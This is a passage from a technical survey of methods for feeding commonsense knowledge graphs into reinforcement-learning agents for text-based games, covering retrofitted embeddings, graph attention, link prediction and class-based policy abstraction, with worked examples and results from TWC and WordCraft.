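The shares are so low partly because the games accept few commands, and a game that accepts "close door" may reject "shut door". Gelhausen therefore judged the commands for three of the adventures by hand and found that 59% to 72% made sense in general, but only 15% to 19% suited the situation. These figures are best treated as rough because Gelhausen helped build the system and was the only judge.

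ConceptNet's contributors also often left out obvious facts. They suggested that a knife can divide pills or free one's soul, but not that a person can pick it up. Adding "take" for every object nearly tripled the number of accepted commands in the text adventures. It helped less in TextWorld, where the agent was already carrying many of the objects. TWC lists the acceptable commands, so an agent mainly needs help choosing among them. The location and class relations are better suited to that.

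### Building class trees

Höpner and colleagues extracted class relations from all three graphs for the same set of TWC objects. With WordNet, their program takes the first synset for each object and follows its hypernyms up to "entity". It then merges the chains wherever they share a synset, so the chains for "skirt" and "shirt" join at "clothing". If the first synset for "jumper" means a person, its chain joins the other two only near the root, and the agent can't apply what it learns about clothing in general to the jumper.

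In DBpedia, the program looks for a node whose label is the object's name. If that node is itself a class in DBpedia's ontology, the program follows subClassOf links up to owl:Thing, the most general class. Otherwise, it follows type links up to owl:Thing. This produces a chain much like WordNet's, and the program merges the chains in the same way.

ConceptNet doesn't fit this procedure because its IsA links don't form a tree. An airplane is an aircraft, a heavier-than-air craft and a fixed-wing aircraft, each with its own node. If the program picked one of these for an airplane and another for a similar object, the two would end up in different classes. Höpner and colleagues therefore kept all the classes for each object. IsA links can also form cycles, so a program that keeps following them may never stop. To prevent this, Höpner and colleagues ended the search after two steps. They also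 kept only links with a weight of at least 1 and class names of at most three words.

These limits are sensible but can remove good classes. For a sweater, they remove "a piece of clothing" if the program counts the article, which makes it four words long, but they keep the three-word "something you wore".

| Game and graph | Objects without a match | Layers above the objects |
|---|---|---|
| TWC, WordNet | 2 of 148 | 9 |
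| TWC, DBpedia | 2 of 148 | 6 |
| TWC, ConceptNet | 6 of 148 | 2 |
| WordCraft, WordNet | 13 of 700 | 16 |

In the WordNet and DBpedia trees, the program attaches an object without a match directly to the root. The object then has no useful class, but this doesn't mislead the agent. Some chains are much longer than others, which leaves layers that group very few objects. Höpner and colleagues merged layers that added little, since each layer requires more computation.

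ConceptNet has only two layers because of the cut-off, so the low number doesn't measure how much ConceptNet contains. The count of missing objects is even easier to misread, because DBpedia and WordNet each miss only two, yet the WordNet tree helped the agent with unseen objects while the DBpedia tree hampered its learning. Höpner and colleagues found that the program had matched many objects to the wrong DBpedia entries and put completely unrelated things in the same class. A designer can catch these errors before training by printing and reading the members of each class.

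## Encoding relations and combining them with text embeddings

A neural network works with numbers, so a triple such as (orange, IsA, citrus) must be converted into numbers, and the designer must decide where they enter the network. The simplest method builds the graph into the word vectors before training. A more elaborate method adds a second network that processes the retrieved triples during the game. A third method trains a model to estimate whether a missing triple is true and uses its estimates to influence the policy directly. On TWC's medium games with unseen objects, the simplest method did better than the elaborate one, unless people picked the triples by hand.

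### Word vectors that already contain the graph

Retrofitting adjusts an existing set of word vectors so that words linked in a graph end up closer together. Faruqui, Dodge and colleagues (2014), in *Retrofitting Word Vectors to Semantic Lexicons*, introduced the method, which works on any set of vectors and doesn't need the text they came from. It looks for the new vectors that make this quantity as small as possible:

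Ψ = Σ_i [ α_i ‖q_i − q̂_i‖² + Σ_j β_ij ‖q_i − q_j‖² ]

Here q̂_i is the original vector of word i, q_i is its new vector, and the inner sum covers every word j that the graph links to i. The first term grows as a word moves away from its original vector, and the second grows with its distance from the linked words. The numbers α_i and β_ij set the balance between the two. Setting the derivative for one word to zero gives a simple update:

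q_i = (α_i q̂_i + Σ_j β_ij q_j) / (α_i + Σ_j β_ij)

A program applies this update to each word in turn, then repeats the whole pass. Ten passes are usually enough, and Faruqui and colleagues needed about five seconds for a graph of 100,000 words.

They set α_i to 1 and β_ij to 1 divided by the number of links that word i has, so each update places the word halfway between its original vector and the average of its neighbours. Suppose few texts mention satsumas, so "satsuma" has the poor vector (0.2, 0.8). The graph links it to "orange" at (0.8, 0.3) and "fruit" at (0.9, 0.1). These neighbours average (0.85, 0.2), so the first update moves "satsuma" to (0.525, 0.5). With the weights of 4 and −3 from the earlier refrigerator example, its score rises from −1.6 to 0.6, so the agent now puts the satsuma in the refrigerator, although it has never practised with one.

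Numberbatch applies this idea to ConceptNet. In *ConceptNet 5.5*, Speer, Chin and Havasi (2016) based each β_ij on the weight of the ConceptNet link, so facts that many contributors agree on have more influence. They also set α_i to zero for words that had no original vector, so those words get their positions entirely from their neighbours. An object too rare for GloVe can therefore still have a usable vector if ConceptNet has an entry for it. They left items with fewer than three links out of the main calculation and later gave each one the average of its neighbours' vectors.

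To complete Numberbatch, Speer and colleagues subtract the average vector from every word's vector, because retrofitting tends to pull all words towards heavily linked ones such as "person". They also retrofit both GloVe and word2vec, another standard set of vectors trained on 100 billion words of Google News, and merge the results into a single set with 300 numbers per word.

The formula includes the weight of a link but not its relation, so an IsA link to citrus and an AtLocation link to Florida both just pull "orange" closer to something. As Speer and colleagues point out, coffee is related to a mug without being similar to one, and ConceptNet's links mostly capture relatedness. This is less of a problem for tidying, because a policy can learn that an object often belongs in a container with a nearby vector. However, the formula does not separate the different meanings of a word. "Jumper"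 still has only one vector, and ConceptNet's links pull it towards people and basketball shots as well as dresses.

The results also depend on which links are used. When Faruqui and colleagues retrofitted GloVe with WordNet's synonyms and class relations, the vectors matched people's similarity ratings more closely on all three tests. FrameNet, which groups words by the kind of situation they describe, made the vectors worse on the same tests. Faruqui and colleagues suggest that its groups are too abstract, since "push" and "growth" can belong to the same one. Retrofitting with WordNet also lowered the score on grammatical analogies, such as "walking" to "walked", by 8.4 percentage points, but this probably matters little for a household agent.

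Numberbatch is attractive to designers because using it only requires loading a different file of vectors. The agent doesn't have to find noun chunks, match them to nodes or filter triples during the game.

### Letting the agent process the retrieved triples

Numberbatch gives each word the same vector in every room, so the vector for "orange" doesn't change if a kitchen has a fruit bowl but no refrigerator. A graph retrieved during the game can be limited to what is in the room, but the agent then needs a network that can handle a graph whose size changes from step to step.

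In 2020, Murugesan and colleagues used a graph convolutional network in the agent they built for their ten-object kitchen. Each node started with its Numberbatch vector, which each layer combined with the vectors of linked nodes. The agent then averaged all the node vectors into one vector for the whole graph. In a twenty-node graph, the refrigerator contributes only a twentieth of that average, whatever the agent is holding. Murugesan and colleagues found it better to also compute a separate graph vector for each command.

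For TWC, they replaced the convolutional layers with graph attention, which learns how much each neighbour should count. Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, define it in three steps. The network first computes a score for each node j linked to node i, including i itself:

e_ij = LeakyReLU(a · [W h_i ; W h_j])

The vectors h_i and h_j represent the two nodes, W is a learned matrix, the semicolon joins two vectors end to end, and a is a learned vector that turns the result into a single number. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers alone and multiplies negative ones by 0.2. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights:

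α_ij = exp(e_ij) / Σ_k exp(e_ik)

Finally, the weighted sum of the neighbours becomes the new vector for node i, usually after one more nonlinear function:

h_i′ = σ(Σ_j α_ij W h_j)

Suppose the retrieved graph links the orange to the fridge and, because of a bad triple, to the wardrobe. The first number in each vector stands for food and the second for cold storage, with negative values of the second standing for clothes storage. The numbers in a trained network don't have such clear meanings. The orange starts at (1, 0), the fridge at (0, 1) and the wardrobe at (0, −1). To keep the arithmetic short, let W leave vectors unchanged, let a be (1, 0, 1, 1), and skip the final function σ.

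| Neighbour of the orange | Score e | exp(e) | Weight α |
|---|---|---|---|
| orange itself | 1 + 1 = 2 | 7.39 | 0.47 |
| fridge | 1 + 1 = 2 | 7.39 | 0.47 |
| wardrobe | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1.00 | 0.06 |

The new vector for the orange is 0.47 × (1, 0) + 0.47 × (0, 1) + 0.06 × (0, −1), or about (0.47, 0.40). It now contains information about cold storage. A plain average would have given (0.33, 0), because the fridge and wardrobe vectors cancel out.

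The formula ranks neighbours in the same order for every object, a limitation that matters when the retrieved graph is noisy. Before LeakyReLU, the score is the sum of a part that depends only on the orange and a part that depends only on the neighbour. The orange's part is the same for every neighbour, so it can't affect their order. In this example, the fridge would also outrank the wardrobe for a shirt linked to both. Veličković and colleagues run several sets of attention weights, called heads, side by side and join their outputs. This helps because different heads can rank the neighbours differently, but each head still uses the same order for every object.

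Here too, the network's input includes which nodes are linked but omits the relation names, so the network cannot distinguish an AtLocation link from a RelatedTo link. The contextual retrieval rule partly compensates for this, since many links between objects and containers concern location.

### When none of the nodes is relevant

Softmax weights always add up to one, so an attention layer distributes its full weight across the graph's nodes even if none of them is useful. Suppose the agent is holding a spoon that has no ConceptNet entry, and the graph contains only an orange and a fridge. If both nodes score −2, each still gets a weight of 0.5, and the agent receives an equal mix of the orange and fridge vectors.

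The TWC agent therefore has an extra vector, called a sentinel, that can receive attention weight instead of the real nodes. If the sentinel scores 1 in the same example, it gets 91% of the weight and each of the others gets under 5%. The idea comes from image captioning. *Knowing When to Look* (Lu, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) notes that a program needs the picture to write "red" or "bird" but not "of", and usually not "sign" after "a red stop". Its sentinel summarises what the program already has in memory, so the program can rely on that when the picture doesn't help.

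A sentinel is especially helpful with unseen objects because many of them have few or no useful triples. But the agent learns when to rely on the sentinel only from the training objects. If those all have good entries in ConceptNet, the agent has little opportunity to learn when to ignore the graph.

### Connecting the graph to the text

At this point, the agent has one vector for each node and one for each word of the observation. Murugesan and colleagues connect them with co-attention, which lets each influence the other. They adapted it from a system for answering questions about a passage, which Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues (2016) described in *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension*. The agent computes a similarity for every pair of node i and word j:

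S_ij = w · [z_i ; h_j ; z_i ∘ h_j]

In this formula, z_i is the node's vector after graph attention, h_j is the word's vector in context, w is a learned vector, and ∘ multiplies two vectors element by element. This product lets a word match one node well and another badly, which the sum in the graph attention formula can't do.

Softmax turns the similarities into two sets of weights. The first gives each node i a weight p_ij for every word j, and the second gives each word j a weight q_jk for every node k. The agent then computes two mixtures for each node:

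A_i = Σ_j p_ij h_j

B_i = Σ_j p_ij Σ_k q_jk z_k

A_i collects the words relevant to the node. B_i uses those words to collect graph nodes relevant to the same part of the text. A learned matrix then compresses [z_i ; A_i ; z_i ∘ A_i ; z_i ∘ B_i] into a new vector for the node.

This may let the agent treat clean and dirty pots differently, because A_i can bring in the word "dirty" from the observation. The agent still has to learn from its rewards that "dirty" makes the dishwasher a better choice than the cupboard.

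The last step is to score the commands. Let s be the vector for the game so far and a_i the vector for command i. The agent uses both to compute a weight for every node, and the weighted sum of the nodes is g_i, the graph vector for that command. For "put orange in refrigerator", training can shift the weight towards the orange and refrigerator nodes. The agent then joins the three vectors and passes them through a small network:

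r_i = [s ; g_i ; a_i]

score_i = W_1 ReLU(W_2 r_i + b_2) + b_1

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and W_1, W_2, b_1 and b_2 are learned. A softmax over all the scores gives the policy. An agent without a graph computes its policy the same way but leaves out g_i.

The agent begins with good Numberbatch vectors for its nodes, but the graph attention, the co-attention and the command weights start untrained, and it has to learn them from the points it earns. In the TWC experiments, each agent had 100 episodes, or plays of a game, to learn from, which is very little for so many layers.

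### The TWC results

Murugesan and colleagues published the TWC results at AAAI 2021. They compared agents that used GloVe or Numberbatch embeddings for the text and had either no graph, a graph retrieved automatically from ConceptNet, or a graph picked by hand. The table gives the mean normalised score and standard deviation over 10 runs.

| Agent | Easy, seen | Easy, unseen | Medium, seen | Medium, unseen | Hard, seen | Hard, unseen |
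|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.86 ± 0.04 | 0.79 ± 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.11 | 0.52 ± 0.18 | 0.54 ± 0.04 | 0.27 ± 0.01 |
| GloVe, automatic graph | 0.89 ± 0.10 | 0.83 ± 0.07 | 0.78 ± 0.07 | 0.56 ± 0.13 | 0.51 ± 0.10 | 0.28 ± 0.05 |
| GloVe, hand-picked graph | 0.92 ± 0.03 | 0.89 ± 0.04 | 0.88 ± 0.03 | 0.71 ± 0.06 | 0.54 ± 0.04 | 0.26 ± 0.11 |
| Numberbatch | 0.96 ± 0.03 | 0.81 ± 0.15 | 0.85 ± 0.06 | 0.80 ± 0.04 | 0.57 ± 0.00 | 0.29 ± 0.02 |
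| Numberbatch, automatic graph | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 0.83 ± 0.03 | 0.87 ± 0.04 | 0.71 ± 0.09 | 0.45 ± 0.00 | 0.25 ± 0.01 |
| Numberbatch, hand-picked graph | 0.92 ± 0.07 | 0.83 ± 0.09 | 0.91 ± 0.06 | 0.84 ± 0.03 | 0.52 ± 0.01 | 0.22 ± 0.05 |

The average number of steps, out of a maximum of 50, was as follows.

| Agent | Easy, seen | Easy, unseen | Medium, seen | Medium, unseen | Hard, seen | Hard, unseen |
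|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 17.6 | 19.9 | 38.0 | 43.7 | 49.2 | 50.0 |
| GloVe, automatic graph | 14.2 | 19.1 | 34.7 | 41.0 | 48.5 | 50.0 |
| GloVe, hand-picked graph | 13.7 | 16.9 | 29.3 | 40.0 | 46.4 | 50.0 |
| Numberbatch | 11.8 | 19.8 | 27.1 | 34.5 | 44.2 | 50.0 |
| Numberbatch, automatic graph | 14.4 | 20.8 | 25.1 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| Numberbatch, hand-picked graph | 13.4 | 18.2 | 23.5 | 30.1 | 42.9 | 50.0 |

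Murugesan and colleagues' scores don't support their statement that the agent with commonsense knowledge beat the text-only agent "in all cases". Adding the automatic graph to a GloVe agent raised the score in five of the six test conditions and lowered it for seen objects in hard games. Adding it to a Numberbatch agent raised the score in only two conditions, and lowered it from 0.80 to 0.71 for unseen objects in medium games. The statement is closer to the truth for the number of steps, since the GloVe agent took fewer steps with the automatic graph than without it in every condition, though the difference was only 0.01 steps for unseen objects in hard games.

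The medium games with unseen objects are the most informative. Switching from GloVe to Numberbatch raised the score by 0.28, while adding the automatic graph to GloVe raised it by 0.04. Even the graph that people picked by hand, knowing the correct locations, added only 0.04 to Numberbatch's score. In the easy games, the scores with unseen objects are all within 0.10 of each other. In the hard games with unseen objects, every agent ran out of time and earned less than 30% of the points, whereas people placed everything in about 18 steps.

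Numberbatch probably did well partly because retrofitting spreads information along chains of links. In Numberbatch, a cap can move closer to a hat rack because both are close to hats, whereas the automatic graph usually has no direct link from an object to its correct location. The Numberbatch agent also had no extra layers to train.

Some of the 0.28 may come from word2vec rather than ConceptNet. Numberbatch includes both, so it draws on a large body of news text that GloVe didn't use. To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to test an agent with GloVe and word2vec merged without the retrofitting. The comparison between GloVe agents has a similar flaw. The nodes of the automatic graph start with Numberbatch vectors, so the agent that uses this graph gains some of Numberbatch's information along with the links.

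All six agents scored lower with unseen objects at every level. At the medium level, the drop was 0.22 for the GloVe agent and 0.05 for the Numberbatch agent, although Murugesan and colleagues describe the drop as similar for all agents. Two other text-only agents they tested, DRRN and KG-A2C, scored slightly higher with unseen objects in the easy games.

The human players' results suggested that some of the games with unseen objects are harder, and the results for BERT, an early language model, support this. Murugesan and colleagues had BERT pick commands without tuning it to the games, so the "unseen" objects were no newer to it than the others. Yet it scored 0.88 on the medium games with seen objects and 0.55 on those with unseen objects, a larger drop than any of the six trained agents had at that level. Whatever made the second set harder for BERT may also explain much of the trained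 agents' drop, so comparing agents on the same set of games is safer than comparing one agent's scores on the two sets.

### Adding a graph of the game itself

An agent can learn from ConceptNet that apples are usually in refrigerators, but not that a particular apple is on the table. The 2020 kitchen agent also had a belief graph, which records the current state of the game in triples such as (apple, on, table). Murugesan and colleagues merged the two graphs at the items that appeared in both and processed the result as a single graph.

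They also tested the merged graph on 20 cooking games, in which the agent has to fetch a single ingredient for a recipe. Every agent with a graph did better than the text-only agent, but adding ConceptNet to the belief graph didn't help. The best agent by far had only the full belief graph, which gave it an unfair advantage because the game itself uses that graph to track its state. ConceptNet had little to contribute in any case. The game places ingredients at random, so knowing where people usually keep a carrot doesn't help the agent find one.

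The TWC agent dropped the belief graph and relied on its recurrent network to keep track of the game. BiKE, a later agent described in *Efficient Text-based Reinforcement Learning by Jointly Leveraging State and Commonsense Graph Representations* (Murugesan, Atzeni and colleagues, 2021), restored the belief graph. It keeps the belief graph and the ConceptNet graph separate and uses two-way attention between them, much as the TWC agent does between words and nodes.

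This arrangement suits tidying. If the belief graph has the apple on the table and ConceptNet has it in the refrigerator, the mismatch shows which object to move and where to put it. In a merged graph, the two facts are two links from the same node, and a network that ignores relation names can't distinguish the current location from the usual one. Murugesan and colleagues report that agents that combined the two kinds of graph did better than their baselines. BiKE still depends on a useful ConceptNet triple, so it doesn't solve the problem of objects with sparse entries.

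### Scoring triples that the graph lacks

ConceptNet lists no location for the food sense of "orange". A link-prediction model can fill such gaps by scoring any possible triple, including those missing from the graph. It learns from regularities among the known triples. For example, if the graph records a person's city of birth, the country of birth is easy to guess.

Trouillon, Welbl and colleagues (2016), in *Complex Embeddings for Simple Link Prediction*, introduced a model called ComplEx. It learns a vector e for each item and a vector w for each relation, and scores a triple (s, r, o) as follows:

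φ(s, r, o) = Re(Σ_k w_rk e_sk ē_ok)

The vectors contain complex numbers, which have the form x + yi, where i² = −1. The bar over e_ok reverses the sign of the part with i, and Re discards that part of the final sum.

The model uses complex numbers because many relations hold in only one direction. With ordinary numbers, this formula would multiply three values for each k, and the order of multiplication makes no difference, so "an orange is in the refrigerator" would get the same score as "a refrigerator is in the orange". If each vector has one complex number, with orange = 1, refrigerator = i and AtLocation = i, the correct triple scores i × 1 × (−i) = 1 and the reversed one scores i × i × 1 = −1. Trouillon and colleagues convert scores to probabilities with 1 / (1 + exp(−φ)), which gives 0.73 for the correct triple and 0.27 for the reversed one. The model can also represent relations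 that hold in both directions, because a relation whose vector has no imaginary part scores the same either way.

Jiang and colleagues used ComplEx to guide an agent in WordCraft. They turned each recipe into four triples. For an airplane made from a bird and metal, these are (bird, combinesWith, metal), (metal, combinesWith, bird), (bird, componentOf, airplane) and (metal, componentOf, airplane). In training, the model has to pick out the correct second item from all the items in the game, given the first item and the relation, and then do the same for the first item. The quantity to minimise is:

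L = Σ [ log Σ_o′ exp φ(s, r, o′) + log Σ_s′ exp φ(s′, r, o) − 2φ(s, r, o) ]

The outer sum covers the known triples, while o′ and s′ each range over every item.

The agent has its own network, which uses word embeddings to compute a score α_i for each item on the table. ComplEx adds two more scores. The first, u_i, measures how well item i combines with the item that the agent has already picked, and the second, v_i, measures how likely it is to be a component of the goal. The agent adds the three together and applies a softmax:

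β_i = λ_α α_i + λ_u u_i + λ_v v_i

A small network sets the three λ values at each step, so the agent can learn when to rely on ComplEx. Suppose the goal is an airplane, the agent has already picked the bird, and the values are λ_α = 1 and λ_u = λ_v = 0.5.

| Item | Agent's own score α | Combines with bird, u | Component of airplane, v | Total β | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| metal | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.95 | 0.62 |
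| bird | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.35 | 0.34 |
| flour | 0.5 | −1.0 | −2.0 | −1.00 | 0.03 |

Without ComplEx, the agent would favour the flour. With it, the agent favours the metal, although the bird is still a fairly strong candidate.

This method preserves relation names, which Numberbatch and graph attention both lose. The agent can learn that componentOf matters more for its first choice and combinesWith for its second. But ComplEx can't produce a useful score for an item that appears in none of its training triples, because training has never adjusted that item's vector. Jiang and colleagues made sure their graph included every item. For an object missing from ConceptNet, the agent would need another source of information, such as the object's text embedding.

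### The original WordCraft results

Jiang and colleagues first tested their agent without ComplEx. It did much better on unseen recipes with GloVe embeddings than with random embeddings, whether the table held one distractor or eight. The random vectors let the agent tell items apart but contain nothing about their meaning, so the gain must come from what GloVe captures about the words, such as the similarity between steel and metal.

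They then added ComplEx and compared two versions of the recipe graph. With the full graph, which included the test recipes, the agent's success rate on unseen recipes rose sharply. Because that graph contained the answers, the result is useful mainly as a check that the agent can use correct information it is given.

Even so, the agent fell short of 100%. To find out why, Jiang and colleagues made it choose using only the scores from ComplEx, and it often picked the same item twice. With componentOf alone, it is bound to do this because an item's score doesn't fall once the agent has picked it. In the airplane example, the bird has the highest score both times. With combinesWith alone, the agent probably repeats items because a few do combine with themselves (hay and hay make a hay bale), and ComplEx seems to have extended that pattern to other items.

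The partial graph contained only the training recipes. With it, the agent reached a given success rate on unseen recipes in fewer training steps, but agents without a graph eventually reached about the same level. This makes sense because the agent can learn everything in the partial graph from its own training tasks. ComplEx helps early in training because it learns the same recipes more quickly.

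The graphs in both versions came from the game's own recipes, so neither version tests a public knowledge graph, although Jiang and colleagues suggest ConceptNet as a source for their method. A model trained on ConceptNet could supply facts missing from the training tasks without containing the test answers. But ConceptNet has no combinesWith relation, so the agent would have to learn to infer which items combine from IsA, AtLocation and its other relations.

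## Learning behaviour for classes of objects

Most of the methods add information about an object to the agent's input, and the agent has to learn from its rewards how to use it. Höpner and colleagues used class relations more directly. Their agent receives the orange as an orange, a citrus, a fruit and so on up the class tree, and learns a separate part of its policy for each description. Anything it has learned about fruit then applies to the orange the first time it encounters one.

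### Replacing objects with their classes

A WordCraft state might contain a goat, a sheep, a spider and a barn. Höpner and colleagues make more general versions of the state by replacing items with their parents in the class tree, starting with the deepest items. If L is the depth of the deepest object and Pa(e) is the parent of item e, step i does this to each item:

φ_i^E(e) = Pa(e) if e is at depth L + 1 − i in the tree, and e otherwise

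Applying the step to every item in the state s gives the abstraction function:

φ_i(s) = {φ_i^E(e) : e ∈ s}

In this example, the goat and the sheep are at depth 5 (the root "entity" is at depth 0), so the first step replaces only those two.

| Level | Goat | Sheep | Spider | Barn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | goat | sheep | spider | barn |
| 2 | ungulate | ungulate | spider | barn |
| 3 | mammal | mammal | arthropod | barn |
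| 4 | vertebrate | vertebrate | invertebrate | farm building |
| 5 | animal | animal | animal | building |

From level 2 upward, swapping the sheep for a second goat doesn't change the state, so the level 2 state will be familiar to an agent that has trained with goats but never with sheep.

The function leaves any word outside the tree unchanged, so an unseen "dirty skirt" can become "dirty clothing". An agent that has washed other dirty clothes can then put the skirt in the same place.

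Some classes are too broad, though. Suppose that milk and bread both become food, and that only the milk earns a point in the refrigerator. Höpner and colleagues define the reward at a more general level as a weighted average over the states that the level groups together:

R′(s′, a) = Σ_s w(s) R(s, a)

The weights w(s) within each group add up to 1. With equal weights, putting food in the refrigerator earns 0.5, and an agent that knows only the class can't place both items correctly. Formal work on state abstraction usually rules out groupings like this. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues, 2026) explains that the strictest definitions require grouped states to have the same rewards and transitions, while looser definitions require only the same action values or the same chosen action. A public graph guarantees none of these, so Höpner and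 colleagues keep every level, including the original objects, and let the agent combine them.

### Adding the levels together

Each level i has its own neural network, NN_i, with its own weights θ_i. The network reads that level's version of the state, s_i, and produces a score for every command. The agent adds up the scores from all n levels and applies a softmax:

π(a | s) = softmax(Σ_{i=1}^{n} NN_i(s_i))

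Höpner and colleagues call this the sum method. It works with any standard policy gradient algorithm, and the networks can run in parallel because none depends on another's output.

The weakness is that the rewards depend only on the total score. Suppose an agent adds object-level and class-level scores to choose between the fridge and a drawer. After training with apples, the fridge's total is 2 higher than the drawer's, so the agent picks the fridge with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or about 0.88. The class level may have learned all of that difference, or it may have learned 0.5 and the object level 1.5. The agent treats apples the same way in both cases, so the rewards don't favour either split.

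The two agents behave differently with an orange. The object level has not been trained on oranges, so its output is more or less arbitrary, for example −0.5 in the second agent.

| How the agent learned about apples | Apple: class + object | Fridge probability | Orange: class + object | Fridge probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at the class level | 2 + 0 | 0.88 | 2 + 0 | 0.88 |
| Mostly at the object level | 0.5 + 1.5 | 0.88 | 0.5 − 0.5 | 0.50 |

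The second agent can classify oranges as fruit but is still equally likely to choose either option. The first agent would choose the fridge with probability 0.82 even if its object level also produced −0.5 for the orange, because its total would be 1.5.

### The residual policy gradient

The ordinary policy gradient changes all the weights θ in the direction that makes well-rewarded actions more likely:

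∇_θ J = E_π[Σ_t ∇_θ log π(a_t | s_t) G]

Here G is the discounted sum of rewards for the game, and ∇_θ is the direction in weight space that raises a quantity fastest. To move more of the learning to the general levels, Höpner and colleagues define a separate policy for each level, which uses that level and all the more general ones:

π_i(a | s) = softmax(Σ_{k=i}^{n} NN_k(s_k))

The policy π_n uses only the broadest classes, and π_1 is the agent's full policy. The full policy equals the product (π_1/π_2)(π_2/π_3)…(π_{n−1}/π_n)π_n, because everything except π_1 cancels. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum with one term per level. Höpner and colleagues then use each level's term to update that level's weights alone. Since π_{i+1} doesn't depend on θ_i, it drops out and leaves the residual policy gradient:

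∇_θ J_res = Σ_{i=1}^{n} E_π[Σ_t ∇_{θ_i} log π_i(a_t | s_t) G]

Each level now starts from the combined scores of the more general levels and learns to correct them. The general levels learn as if the more specific ones didn't exist.

When an agent puts an apple in the fridge and earns a point, the update to the fridge's advantage is proportional to 1 minus the fridge's probability. For the agent that learned about apples mostly at the object level, this factor is 1 − 0.88 = 0.12 at both levels under the ordinary gradient. Under the residual gradient, it is still 0.12 at the object level, but the class level's factor is calculated from its own policy, which gives the fridge a probability of only 0.62. That makes the factor 0.38, so the class-level update is about three times as large.

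Höpner and colleagues write that this forces the agent to learn at the most abstract level, which slightly overstates the effect. At the start of training, both levels have scores near zero and get about the same update, so the object level still learns something about apples. The difference builds up later, because the class level keeps learning after the combined policy is already good.

The agent can also learn exceptions at the object level. If the class level gives the fridge an advantage of 1 for all food, the agent can learn an object-level value of −3 for bread. The total is then −2, and the probability of the bread going into the fridge falls to 0.12.

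### A toy test with artificial classes

Before using real graphs, Höpner and colleagues tested both methods on an artificial tree where they controlled how useful the classes were. The root has 7 branches, each of those has 10, and nodes in the next two layers have 8 each, giving 4,480 leaves. Each leaf stands for an object, and every node has a random vector. The agent sees one leaf, picks one of five actions and earns a point for the correct one. Leaves under the same class at a chosen level share the same correct action.

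For the test, Höpner and colleagues gave the tree new leaves with new random vectors and kept the same classes. They compared the sum and residual methods with an agent that saw only the leaves and with an "oracle" that saw only the classes at the level that determined the answers. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

- **Clean classes.** Both methods learned as quickly as the oracle and did as well on new leaves. The agent without classes had no basis for recognising a new leaf, because its vector was random.
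- **Noisy classes.** Each leaf had a 50% chance of getting a random correct action instead of its class's action. The oracle couldn't learn these exceptions. The other agents learned them all in training, but this was no help with new leaves, and the sum method's score fell further than the residual method's.
- **Ambiguous classes.** Each class in the layer above the leaves contained only one leaf, so in training the leaf and its class were equally good guides to the answer. The residual method did better on new leaves, since the sum method had relied too much on the leaf itself.

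As in the apple and orange example, if apples are the only fruit in the training games, the rewards don't show whether the agent is learning about apples or about fruit. In the clean tree, each class had eight leaves, so the class networks received far more training than any single leaf, which is probably why plain summing worked well enough there.

Höpner and colleagues also built a version for Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action instead of learning a policy directly. Each level learns to adjust the values from the level above it. The results on the artificial tree were much the same, but they didn't try this version in TWC or WordCraft.

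### The modified TWC test

The games in this test had two rooms, two objects to put away and three distractors, objects already in their proper places. The agents trained on the enlarged set of 90 games. Every agent used the recurrent network and Numberbatch embeddings from the earlier TWC work, so any benefit from adding classes was on top of embeddings that already contained a good deal of information from ConceptNet.

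The hand-made classes group objects by how they behave in the game, including where they earn a point, so whoever assigns a class to an unseen object already knows where it belongs. The scores of agents that use these classes are therefore best treated as an upper limit. The table gives means over 10 seeds, with standard deviations for the scores.

| Agent | Score, seen objects | Score, unseen objects | Steps, seen objects | Steps, unseen objects |
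|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added knowledge | 0.91 ± 0.04 | 0.85 ± 0.05 | 26.0 | 29.4 |
| Location relations | 0.90 ± 0.04 | 0.86 ± 0.06 | 24.8 | 28.7 |
| Hyperbolic embeddings | 0.83 ± 0.06 | 0.75 ± 0.14 | 30.6 | 33.9 |
| WordNet classes, sum | 0.88 ± 0.10 | 0.87 ± 0.17 | 25.7 | 26.2 |
| WordNet classes, residual | 0.93 ± 0.02 | 0.94 ± 0.02 | 23.3 | 24.0 |
| Hand-made classes, sum | 0.97 ± 0.02 | 0.96 ± 0.02 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
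| Hand-made classes, residual | 0.96 ± 0.03 | 0.96 ± 0.02 | 21.3 | 20.0 |

With WordNet classes and the residual method, the agent did as well with unseen objects as with familiar ones. It scored 0.94, which is 0.09 more than the agent without added knowledge, and finished about five steps sooner. The difference in score has a standard error of about 0.02, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. This gain in score is about twice what a Numberbatch agent got from the hand-picked graph with unseen objects in TWC's original medium games.

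The games with unseen objects don't seem to have been harder in this test than those with seen objects, since both agents with hand-made classes took slightly fewer steps in them. The drop from 0.91 to 0.85 for the agent without added knowledge is therefore more clearly due to the unseen objects than similar drops in the original test were.

The evidence that the residual method outperforms plain summing is weaker than the averages suggest. Plain summing with WordNet classes scored 0.87 with a standard deviation of 0.17, which is roughly what nine runs at 0.92 and one at 0.40 would produce. Höpner and colleagues do report that some runs learned well at first and then collapsed towards the end of training. With hand-made classes, the two methods were practically tied. The residual method seems to be more reliable when the class tree has many layers and some mistakes, as WordNet's does.

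Location relations sped up training about as much as the WordNet classes did, but raised the unseen-object score only from 0.85 to 0.86. This fits the original TWC results, since ConceptNet links few objects directly to their correct locations. A class, by contrast, works for every object that the tree has sorted correctly.

The WordNet agent learned in fewer games than the agent without classes, with an average lead of up to 20 episodes out of 100. However, each step took longer to compute because the agent used a network for every level. When Höpner and colleagues measured reward against time on the same workstation, the two agents performed about equally well. A designer who can generate games easily would therefore choose the class method for its performance on unseen objects, not to save training time.

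### Hyperbolic embeddings

The poor result for hyperbolic embeddings is surprising, because they are very good at representing class trees. *Poincaré Embeddings for Learning Hierarchical Representations* (Nickel and Kiela, 2017) explains why they suit trees. The number of nodes in a tree grows exponentially with depth, but the circumference of an ordinary circle grows only in proportion to its radius, so a large tree doesn't fit neatly on a flat page. In hyperbolic space, the circumference also grows exponentially.

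Nickel and Kiela place each item inside a ball of radius 1 and measure the distance between two points u and v as:

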